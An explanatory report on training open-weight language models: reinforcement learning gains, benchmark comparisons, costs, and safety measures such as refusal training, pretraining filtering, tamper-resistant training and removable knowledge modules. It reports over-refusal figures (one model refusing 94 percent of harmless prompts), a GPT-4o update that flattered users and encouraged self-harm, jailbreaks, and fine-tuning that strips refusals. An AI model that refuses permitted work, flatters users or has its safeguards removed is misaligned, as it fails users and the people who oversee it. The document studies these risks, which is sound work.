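Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If training only improves reliability, pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k. In the programming stage of Rufus-Air, pass@1 rose by 7.3 points and pass@8 by only 2.3, from 85.1 to 87.4. Most of the gain therefore came on problems that the model could already solve within eight tries. But pass@8 had less room to rise. As a share of the problems unsolved before this stage, the gains were 23 percent for pass@1 and 15 percent for pass@8, which are much closer in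 proportion.

Ettinger and colleagues built the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model on the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, which scores 57.6 on AIME 2025. After SFT on short answers, the Instruct model scored 7.2. DPO raised this to 20.4 and reinforcement learning to 32.5. Because the model had learned to solve many of these problems before the SFT on short answers, DPO and reinforcement learning may mostly have restored an ability that the short-answer style had suppressed.

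However, skills can build on each other. Once a model solves easier problems reliably, it sometimes succeeds at harder ones, and those successes provide a training signal too. In Olmo 3 RL-Zero, where reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, pass@32 on AIME rose along with pass@1. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that training pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities. But as with the similar result for DPO, the base model might have found the same solutions in several hundred attempts.

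Undisclosed pretraining data has confused this debate, because reinforcement learning can bring out memorized answers to test questions, which raises scores just as better reasoning would. Some other apparent gains came from the prompt format. A base model can do badly because the format is unfamiliar, and fixing it sometimes helped more than the training did.

Ettinger and colleagues checked whether Olmo 3 had memorized test questions by training the base model with random rewards, a method that had raised the scores of some other models. Olmo 3's scores stayed flat or fell on every test, so the gains from correct rewards in Olmo 3 RL-Zero are unlikely to come from memorization.

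They also found that the base model's training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. They compared two early base models trained on different data in the last part of base training. The one whose data had too little worked reasoning did not learn to write longer solutions, go back after a mistake or check its answers. The final Olmo 3 base model had seen many examples of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

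The evidence suggests that much of the measured gain from reinforcement learning comes from using existing abilities more reliably, while some of it seems to extend what the model can do, within limits set by the base model. A developer who publishes a strong base model but withholds the chat model therefore holds back less than the difference between the two models' test scores suggests, as long as others have suitable problems, a way to check the answers and enough computing power to generate attempts.

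## How good the resulting models are, what they cost and what they depend on

When two chat models score differently, it is usually hard to tell whether the cause is the base model or the post-training. Comparing chat models built on the same base avoids this problem, and three companies have each built one on GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Z.ai, the Chinese company that made the base, used a largely private recipe for GLM-4.5-Air. Prime Intellect, which develops open training software, published the recipe for its version, INTELLECT-3. Amazon also published its recipe, for Rufus-Air.

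### Three chat models from one base

Chang and colleagues ran all three models through the same test software. The table gives nine of their 20 results.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 36.0 | 36.5 | 65.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
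| BrowseComp (web research) | 22.7 | 12.3 | 37.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 55.0 | 54.6 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Rufus-Air came first on 19 of the 20 tests, all except creative writing, though some of the margins are smaller than the noise. A recipe built on public data can therefore beat the developer's own post-training of the same base model. The lead is large on instruction following and software repair.

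But INTELLECT-3's recipe is public too, and it trails GLM-4.5-Air on seven of these nine tests. The skills a group trains for seem to matter more than whether it publishes the recipe. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. It had no separate set of instruction-following tasks, and only about 54,000 of the roughly six million SFT examples were specifically about following instructions. Amazon gave instruction following its own training stage, and the IFBench scores differ by 47.6 points. On AIME 2026 and GPQA, all three models are within about four points of each other.

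The comparison favours Rufus-Air in some ways. Z.ai released GLM-4.5-Air in the summer of 2025, more than a year before Amazon published its recipe, and several of Amazon's datasets did not exist then. Chang and colleagues also ran most of the tool-use tests in the same software, with the same tools, that they had used to train Rufus-Air, whereas INTELLECT-3 was trained on software repair with a different set of tools.

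The result therefore shows that public data has overtaken a private recipe that was about a year old. Newer company models of similar size are still ahead on some benchmarks. The published scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 122 billion weights, are 86.6 on GPQA, 72.0 on SWE-bench Verified and 63.8 on BrowseComp, though it has a different base model and the scores come from different test software. On IFBench it is level with Rufus-Air. Although Amazon used public data, it is also hardly a typical open group, because its engineers had 512 high-end processors for SFT alone.

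### Fully open models against open-weight ones

Rufus-Air and INTELLECT-3 are both built on a base model whose training data is secret. For fully open models, the most complete comparison is in the Olmo 3 report, where Ettinger and colleagues test Olmo 3.1 Think against other models with 27 to 70 billion weights. The table shows five of these models, of which Olmo and K2-V2 are fully open and the other three are open-weight.

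| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 56.3 | 13.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
| IFBench | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 | 23.8 | 36.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| GPQA | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (AI-judged chat) | 69.1 | not tested | 75.6 | 26.2 | 81.9 |

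Olmo beats Qwen 3 32B in mathematics and, by a wide margin, on IFBench, a test that several of Olmo's own researchers created. It is behind in programming, and almost ten points behind on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. One would expect that last gap, because Olmo's base model was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. Against Qwen 3 VL 32B, a later Alibaba model that can also read images, Olmo loses on 11 of 16 tests. Olmo's knowledge is weaker either because it is fully open or because its makers could not afford as much training, but full openness did not prevent strong reasoning.

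The chipmaker AMD has since produced Instella, a small fully open model that scores slightly higher than the smaller Olmo. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 73.2 for it across tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, following instructions and chat. Olmo 3 7B Think averages 72.0, and two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, average 70.5 and 69.7. Leads this small could change with a different choice of tests. Instella uses only 2.8 billion weights for each token, which makes it fast, but a user has to keep all 16 billion in memory.

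AMD's model, Instella, also owes much to Olmo's openness. Liu and colleagues took most of their SFT examples, all their preference pairs and their instruction-following prompts from the Allen Institute's Dolci datasets. When they first ran DPO on those pairs, the model became less accurate. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, and a mechanism that spreads work evenly among its experts was still running. DPO changed which expert ranked first for 54 percent of tokens with the mechanism on, compared with 5 percent with it off. The loss of accuracy also went away when it was off.

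### What the scores can and cannot show

A benchmark score depends on the software that runs the test as well as on the model. On AIME 2025, Senghaas and colleagues report 88.0 for INTELLECT-3 and 82.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, while Chang and colleagues report 83.8 and 84.2. INTELLECT-3's lead on LiveCodeBench is more believable because it appears in both reports (7.8 points in one and 10.5 in the other).

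Scores on tests that involve tools vary even more. Chang and colleagues found that changing the model that plays the customer in Tau2-Bench could by itself change a score by up to 23.7 points. On BrowseComp, taking away the scratchpad they had given the model for its findings lowered its score by 10.7 points, while the training stage for web search had added only 3.0.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives the same warning about published scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026, and by September the best score had reached 97 percent. The test can still separate a model at 46 percent from one at 66, but the top scores are too close to 100 percent to rank the leading models well.

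In the last row of the Olmo table, where an AI judges chat answers, Qwen 2.5 32B ranks first, although it is the weakest of the five models in mathematics, programming and science. The distilled DeepSeek model solves four times as many AIME problems but ranks last. A model can be pleasant to use without being good at competition mathematics, which most people don't ask a chatbot for. An AI judge can assess whether an answer is clear, direct and on topic, but it is a poor check on whether the answer is true, particularly when the judge also lacks the relevant facts.

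Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Chang and colleagues used only Claude Sonnet 4 to judge Arena-Hard, so Rufus-Air's deficit in creative writing reflects one model's judgments, and human readers might disagree. NVIDIA has published Arena-Hard scores for other models without naming the judge or the baseline model, so those scores can't be compared with Rufus-Air's. These tests are best for detecting large changes, such as a training stage that ruins a model's prose. They can't show which of two developers' models is better when the scores differ by only a few points.

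**Contamination.** Groups that start from GLM-4.5-Air-Base can screen their own data for test questions, but not the data Z.ai used to train the base model. This is less of a problem for comparing the three chat models, because they all start with whatever the base model memorized, although some kinds of post-training may draw out memorized material better than others.

Tests newer than a model give a cleaner check on whether it memorized the answers. AIME 2026 took place months after Z.ai released GLM-4.5-Air, and INTELLECT-3 also predates the contest. GLM-4.5-Air scored 86.5 on the 2026 contest and 84.2 on the 2025 one, while INTELLECT-3 scored 82.6 and 83.8. If the models had relied heavily on memorization for the 2025 problems, both should have done clearly worse on the new ones.

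SWE-bench Verified has no such protection. The fixes for its bugs are public on GitHub, and a base model's training data may include them. Amazon and Prime Intellect also trained on a dataset drawn partly from SWE-bench's official training set. This is legitimate, but it means the test measures skill at familiar kinds of work more than general programming ability.

### What training costs

Ettinger and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of costs. The 56-day run that produced Olmo 3 Think 32B would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The table applies the same price to other projects. Rental prices vary by processor and contract, so the dollar figures are rough estimates.

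| Work | Processors | Time | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, everything | 1,024 | 56 days | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
| Its post-training | Up to 1,024 | 9 days | At most 221,000 | At most $440,000 |
| Further reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think | 224 | 21 days | 113,000 | $226,000 |
| Rufus-Air, SFT only | 512 | 13 days | 160,000 | $320,000 |
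| INTELLECT-3, all training and experiments | 512 | 2 months | At most 740,000 | At most $1.5 million |

Post-training someone else's base model takes less processor time than training one from scratch, but not always much less. If Prime Intellect kept its cluster busy for the full two months, it used more than half as much processor time as the Allen Institute needed for an entire model, though a smaller one.

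Some of this spending is avoidable with hindsight. Rufus-Air's SFT took 832 node-days (a node is a machine with eight processors), or 160,000 processor-hours, but Chang and colleagues kept the version produced after the first 85,000. A group that follows the published recipe can stop earlier. The Allen Institute's nine days of post-training also include trials in which it ran SFT with four learning rates at once, because nobody can yet predict which rate will suit a new base model.

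None of these figures includes salaries, and the Olmo total leaves out the earlier experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. Training a model to use tools adds other costs. Amazon's service for running code in isolated machines costs about $10,000 a month to maintain. Running the BrowseComp test once takes around 100,000 searches and page visits, which cost a few hundred dollars.

*From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a full post-training pipeline that one researcher, Siri, ran on a single machine with eight older processors in "a matter of weeks". At $2 an hour per processor, each week would cost about $2,700. Siri started from Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 base model, which has 1 billion weights, and used the public recipe and datasets of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. The pipeline began with four passes over 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning and instructions,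 followed by SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from about 2 percent to 72 percent, though the starting score may have been low partly because the answer format was unfamiliar. On IFEval, it scored 57 percent, above the 47 percent that Siri measured for Meta's chat version of the model. Its GPQA score hardly changed, rising from 23 to 27 percent on a test where guessing gives 25. Reinforcement learning took longer than the other three stages combined.

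Siri also had to drop the longest examples from preference training, because the frozen copy of the model used in that stage took up too much of the single machine's memory. Siri suspects that dropping them distorted the stage's results. One person can now reproduce the method, but the resulting model is small and knows little science. Chang and colleagues expect users of their recipe to have tens of machines.

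### Borrowed weights and second-hand answers

Most of these budgets are possible because a company had already paid for the base model. Z.ai did so in the case of Amazon and Prime Intellect, and Meta did in Siri's.

Most open groups also train on answers generated by other AI models. For 12 of the 17 datasets in Rufus-Air's SFT mix, Chang and colleagues name AI models that generated answers, and a thirteenth derives from conversations with ChatGPT. DeepSeek-R1 generated most of INTELLECT-3's SFT data. "Public data" in these recipes means data that anyone can download, and companies' models generated much of it.

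Developers also rely on other models during reinforcement learning, where a program is supposed to set the reward. For Rufus-Air, a large Qwen model wrote the instruction-following prompts and the programs that check them, a smaller Qwen model graded the web research, and the reward model for the last stage was built on Qwen. A blind spot in the Qwen family could therefore enter training at several points, and other groups' models trained with the same Qwen models would have it too.

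Fully open models are more independent, but not completely. The Allen Institute and AMD trained their own base models, then trained them further on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models whose training data is secret. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, "fully open and sovereign". It represents how a model is made as a network, where each dataset or set of weights is a point and each computation is a link. A model meets the standard only if everything upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies.

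It is hard to decide where upstream ends. Lin and colleagues accept that nobody can trace a web corpus back to all its authors, so they stop at datasets that researchers commonly use, and describe this as a judgement call. Olmo 3 passes if Dolci counts as such a dataset, but fails if the trace continues to the models that generated Dolci's answers.

### If the releases stopped

There has been no general halt in open-weight releases, so the effects of one can only be inferred. At first, groups would still have the weights and datasets they had downloaded, and they could keep using existing teacher models to generate answers. Reinforcement learning would also continue, because it depends more on problems and a way to check the answers than on a better teacher.

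However, the base models would become outdated, because their knowledge would stop at the date of their last training data. Imitation would also stop helping once student models came close to the best teacher model available, as it did for Olmo 3. Meanwhile, closed developers would keep building better base models. Progress on open models would probably continue in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, and slow down most in factual knowledge and open-ended writing.

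Some groups could train replacements. Small models are already cheap to train: *Puro-2B* (2026) sets a budget of $5,090 for a model of about 2 billion weights, trained on processors sold for gaming. Olmo shows that a nonprofit can train a model with 32 billion weights. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that measure, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the largest open models, needed about nine times as much pretraining compute as Olmo 3 32B. At Olmo's price and efficiency, one successful run would cost around $20 million. A government or a large company could pay that, but most of the groups that now build on such models could not.

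Doing without teacher models is harder still, at least for a general assistant. Lin and colleagues managed it for a narrower task, training a reranker, which scores how relevant a document is to a search query. They trained a base model on public text and fine-tuned it on a public dataset, with no answers from another model, using a handful of processors for most of their experiments. Their reranker is competitive with those built on companies' open weights. They do not attempt general reasoning or programming, and they expect their first complete search systems to rely on a proprietary model for part of the work. A group that wanted to train an assistant without a teacher model would have to return to human-written answers, like those of OpenAssistant and Aya, or have its own base model generate examples, as the Self-Instruct researchers did with GPT-3.

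Companies that release open models seem more likely to withhold some of them than to stop releasing them entirely. Alibaba has already withheld the base model of Qwen 3 32B and released only the finished chat model, so anyone who wants to change its behaviour has to train on top of Alibaba's post-training instead of replacing it. The larger open models also come mainly from a few Chinese companies. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, most recent Western open-weight releases are smaller models, with exceptions such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. If the Chinese companies changed their release policies, open groups would lose much of what they currently build on.

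## Safety training in open recipes and what is left of it after release

Open groups teach a model to refuse harmful requests the way they teach other skills, with example answers and preference pairs. Keeping the model safe becomes much harder once they publish the weights, because anyone can change the weights that produce the refusals, and the download doesn't include the protections around a hosted model. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that would still work after release, mainly ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of the published weights.

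### How open recipes teach refusal

The Allen Institute uses three public datasets for safety training. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should decline, including dangerous requests, questions with a false premise and tasks a text model can't do. WildGuardMix combines synthetic prompts with ones that users sent to chatbots. WildJailbreak concentrates on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. It also has harmless prompts in the same style, so that a model doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks odd.

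These sets supply 10,227, 38,315 and 41,100 examples in the SFT data for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, together about 4 percent of the total. They also supply 11,881 of the 200,000 preference prompts, or about 6 percent. The reinforcement learning data has no separate safety set.

Ettinger and colleagues measure safety as an average over six tests. Four score only how well the model handles harmful prompts. The other two, XSTest and WildJailbreak, also check for needless refusals. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them. The table shows the six-test average and WildJailbreak's separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts.

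| Model | Safety average | Harmful jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless lookalikes answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B after SFT | 65.8 | 23.4 | 99.1 |
| After DPO | 67.7 | 27.5 | 98.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 39.0 | 98.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 68.8 | 25.6 | 99.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | 88.5 | 99.6 | 5.7 |

The 7-billion-weight model became safer at each stage with almost no increase in needless refusals, but the finished model still complied with most of the harmful jailbreaks. The larger model improved far more when the team continued its reinforcement learning to make Olmo 3.1, which refuses about 19 of the 250 harmless prompts, up from about one for its predecessor. It is unclear why training without a safety set had this effect. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes safety examples, so the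 judge model may have rewarded refusals on those prompts.

K2-V2 has the best average in the table, yet it refuses 94 percent of the harmless lookalikes. Four of the six tests cannot lower its score for that, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the problem. It does much better on XSTest, at 87.9, so it probably handles ordinary questions with alarming words reasonably well.

Preference training can also make a model refuse less often. The larger Olmo 3.1 Instruct answered 86.9 percent of the harmless prompts after SFT and 99.6 percent after DPO, but the share of harmful jailbreaks it refused fell from 83.5 to 51.5 percent.

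None of this removes hazardous knowledge from the model, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) makes the same point about refusal training and filters in general. The team also ran part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could be relevant to weapons or attacks. The larger Think model answered 59.8 percent correctly after SFT and 67.3 percent as Olmo 3.1, while also becoming better at refusing. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can undo the refusals, sometimes by accident.

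### Safeguards that only a host can apply

A company that hosts a model can use safeguards besides refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these safeguards and why they fail when people run the model themselves.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | A separate program blocks harmful requests and answers | The user can run the weights without that program |
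| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse in its logs | Conversations never reach the developer |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who may use the model | Nobody needs an account |
| Later fixes | The developer updates the model for everyone at once | Old copies work as before |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | People can keep and share their copies |

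In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which Casper and colleagues say had over 3 million downloads a month.

Some of these safeguards still apply when people use an open model through a hosting company, which can run filters and close accounts. A business that runs the model itself may also want the filters, which is a good reason to publish them with the weights. But these safeguards don't stop someone determined to misuse the model, who can switch to another host or rent a machine to run it.

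*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, notes that jailbreaks also work on closed models, even heavily protected ones. But a closed model's developer can respond to a successful jailbreak after discovering it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous subjects. If it works, an attacker can't recover that knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. They have to teach the model the subject, which takes data and effort.

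O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of data. They wanted the filtered models to lack knowledge related to biological threats but to be otherwise normal. Their filter has two steps:

- A program searches each document for terms from a list. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training set.
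- A small language model trained to recognize the unwanted material reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The second step took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train a model. For most of the training data, the researchers were stricter and removed every document that the word list flagged, 8.4 percent in all. This also removed a lot of harmless text about biology.

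The biology part of WMDP is an imperfect measure of what the filtered models failed to learn, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

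The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Defences added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues claim little for the absolute number of steps, since someone able to run 100 can probably run many more at little cost. They think good data would be harder to obtain. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its questions and related datasets, even though these are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

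**Knowledge in the prompt.** Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers built a 1,000-question test and ran it with and without a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. This matters less when the answer is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model, and more when the hard part is combining many sources, which the test did not measure.

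**Behaviour.** Filtering training data seems to keep knowledge out of a model, but not tendencies such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, while a model can pick up a tendency without precise knowledge. It may also need some examples of bad behaviour to recognize what it should avoid.

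The test models were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked best when it removes a whole scientific field. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because defenders need much of what attackers know. It also overlaps with the programming and software repair that open recipes teach on purpose, so removing it could make the model less useful.

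OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. For gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without that cut. The two did about equally well in biology. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, since a model still has many chances to learn the same facts from half of a large dataset. But it does show that developers have to test the result, because "filtered" could describe either this milder approach or a stricter one.

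Most of the open groups described so far could not use this safeguard, because the developer who does the pretraining has to apply it, and these groups start from someone else's base model. Later training stages could also weaken it. An open group that filtered its own pretraining data and then fine-tuned on answers from an unfiltered teacher model might put some of the missing knowledge back.

### Training that resists later change

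A developer who already has a base model can try to make its safety training harder to undo. Most methods for this bring out the unwanted behaviour during training and then train against it. In latent adversarial training, for example, the developer disturbs the model's internal signals to produce unwanted answers while training it not to give them. Circuit breaking changes the model's internal response to harmful material so that it can't process the material properly, and is meant to leave its other responses unchanged.

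O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on their unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. Before anyone changed the weights, it suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did. But its effect faded quickly under further training, even on unrelated text, and this did not happen with the filtered models. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection of circuit breaking without meaning to.

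Circuit breaking did help with a weakness of filtering, as it made a filtered model much worse at using threat-related information in the prompt. Using both methods gave the best protection overall, but no defence in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

Besides filtering, the researchers tried to teach the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers to include errors and added these to the last part of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

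*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the best tamper-resistant methods still withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. Developers have begun to use some of these ideas in real releases, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* says their effect on actual attackers is uncertain. Casper and colleagues expect that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. On that view, safeguards can realistically only make misuse slower and more expensive, and methods that fail after a few hundred steps add little delay or expense.

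### Removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer could train one model with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and another without it for the public, but would have to pay for pretraining twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both from a single run.

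Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input signal, $E_{\text{core}}$ is the part that is always active, and $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off.

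When the model trains on virology text, its virology module is on and always learns from the text. The shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialist knowledge should collect in the module. During general training, the software sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. Before a public release, the developer would delete the modules for dangerous subjects.

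Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. They measured the model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicts text on that subject, and expressed this as a share of an ordinary model's training, so a score of 0.6 means that it predicts the text as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training.

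GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, and took about a fifth of the training compute to produce five versions. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects against 0.85 (lower is better). Unlabelled virology text still tended to train the virology module, whereas with filtering it trained the whole model. Tolerating missing labels could be useful in practice, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

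A model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant of the removed subject. Much of that score probably reflects ordinary language skills, which help a model predict any text. In experiments with models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger models retained relatively less of the removed subject under both GRAM and filtering. This is encouraging for the filtering results too, although even the largest of these models is tiny compared with DeepSeek V4.

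The recovery test was also much less demanding than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many, and they expect more data to bring back some of the knowledge. They did not test whether the separation survives post-training. A module can also hold only what is separable from the rest of the model, so if skill in attacking software is mostly skill in programming, it will end up in the shared part.

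A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in many of the tests. In this method, the developer trains a base model on filtered data, then trains a small add-on on the sensitive subject and keeps the add-on private. GRAM was better when several subjects had to be available together or labels were missing. A nonprofit that plans to publish only one version has less reason to use either method, since ordinary filtering requires just one training run.

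In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic listed this research among the promising ways to make them safer. Others have since tried variations. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* moves hazardous knowledge into new experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and the developer removes those experts before release. *Pristine Models* (2026) uses a detachable branch and reports that unsafe knowledge separates poorly unless the training explicitly controls where it goes.

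### Testing the worst version before release

People can modify an open-weight model after its release, so testing only the published version can miss the main risk. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it.

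OpenAI's researchers trained private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert skills and possibly millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They wanted to know whether gpt-oss was more capable in these fields than existing models, how far stronger methods could raise its scores, and how easily others could apply those methods after release. They did not try to determine whether the model reached OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

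In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led by one point on that one. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3. It was usually somewhat better than the best open-weight models of the time, but on most tests at least one of them already came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no version did better than o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

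Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' biology capabilities but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI cites this conclusion as one reason for going ahead with the release.

The method is much more informative than counting refusals, but it only estimates the worst case, and a more skilled attacker might do better. OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools, and most of the tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI did not give competing open models the same treatment, so it probably underestimated them, which made its conclusion more cautious. It also had an interest in releasing the model it was judging.

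The hacking result is a poor guide to newer models, because many failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, and models have since improved greatly at long tasks. Official testers have now examined newer open models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. If every developer compares its model with the last open release, each increase in risk can look small while the total becomes dangerous. They therefore recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

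Some developers limit access to a model for a period before they publish its weights. During that time, they can still watch for unexpected uses, fix the model or decide to keep it closed. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes staged releases as part of the company's approach, along with testing its open-weight model Inkling and researching how to separate dangerous abilities from general ones.

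## The case for open release

In July 2026, press reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organizations opposed such restrictions in an open letter published on July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model on release and can hardly trace or reverse modified versions. But they reject prohibition, citing access, competition, customers' control, concentrated power and security. Other writers have added arguments about national independence, dissidents and science.

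### Who signed the letter

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open-weights letter in his first post on X, but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it. The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing.

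Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that two of those three, Google and OpenAI, signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Willison counted 235 signers on August 2. A day later, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the same text, listed more than 270, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

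A company's business often predicts its position. As Axios points out, Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they hold. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the companies' support was genuine. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

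### Access, cost and competition

The signers argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. An organization can pay for an expensive closed model for problems that require one and run a small, specialized open model for everything else.

Many developers build on open models. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) counted more than 38,000 shared derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures measure uploads, so they include experiments that nobody uses. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Companies Say the Risks of 'Open' Artificial Intelligence Models Are Worth It* reported that leaders from Capital One, ServiceNow and CrowdStrike valued open models because they cost less and could be customized. ServiceNow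 and CrowdStrike later signed the letter.

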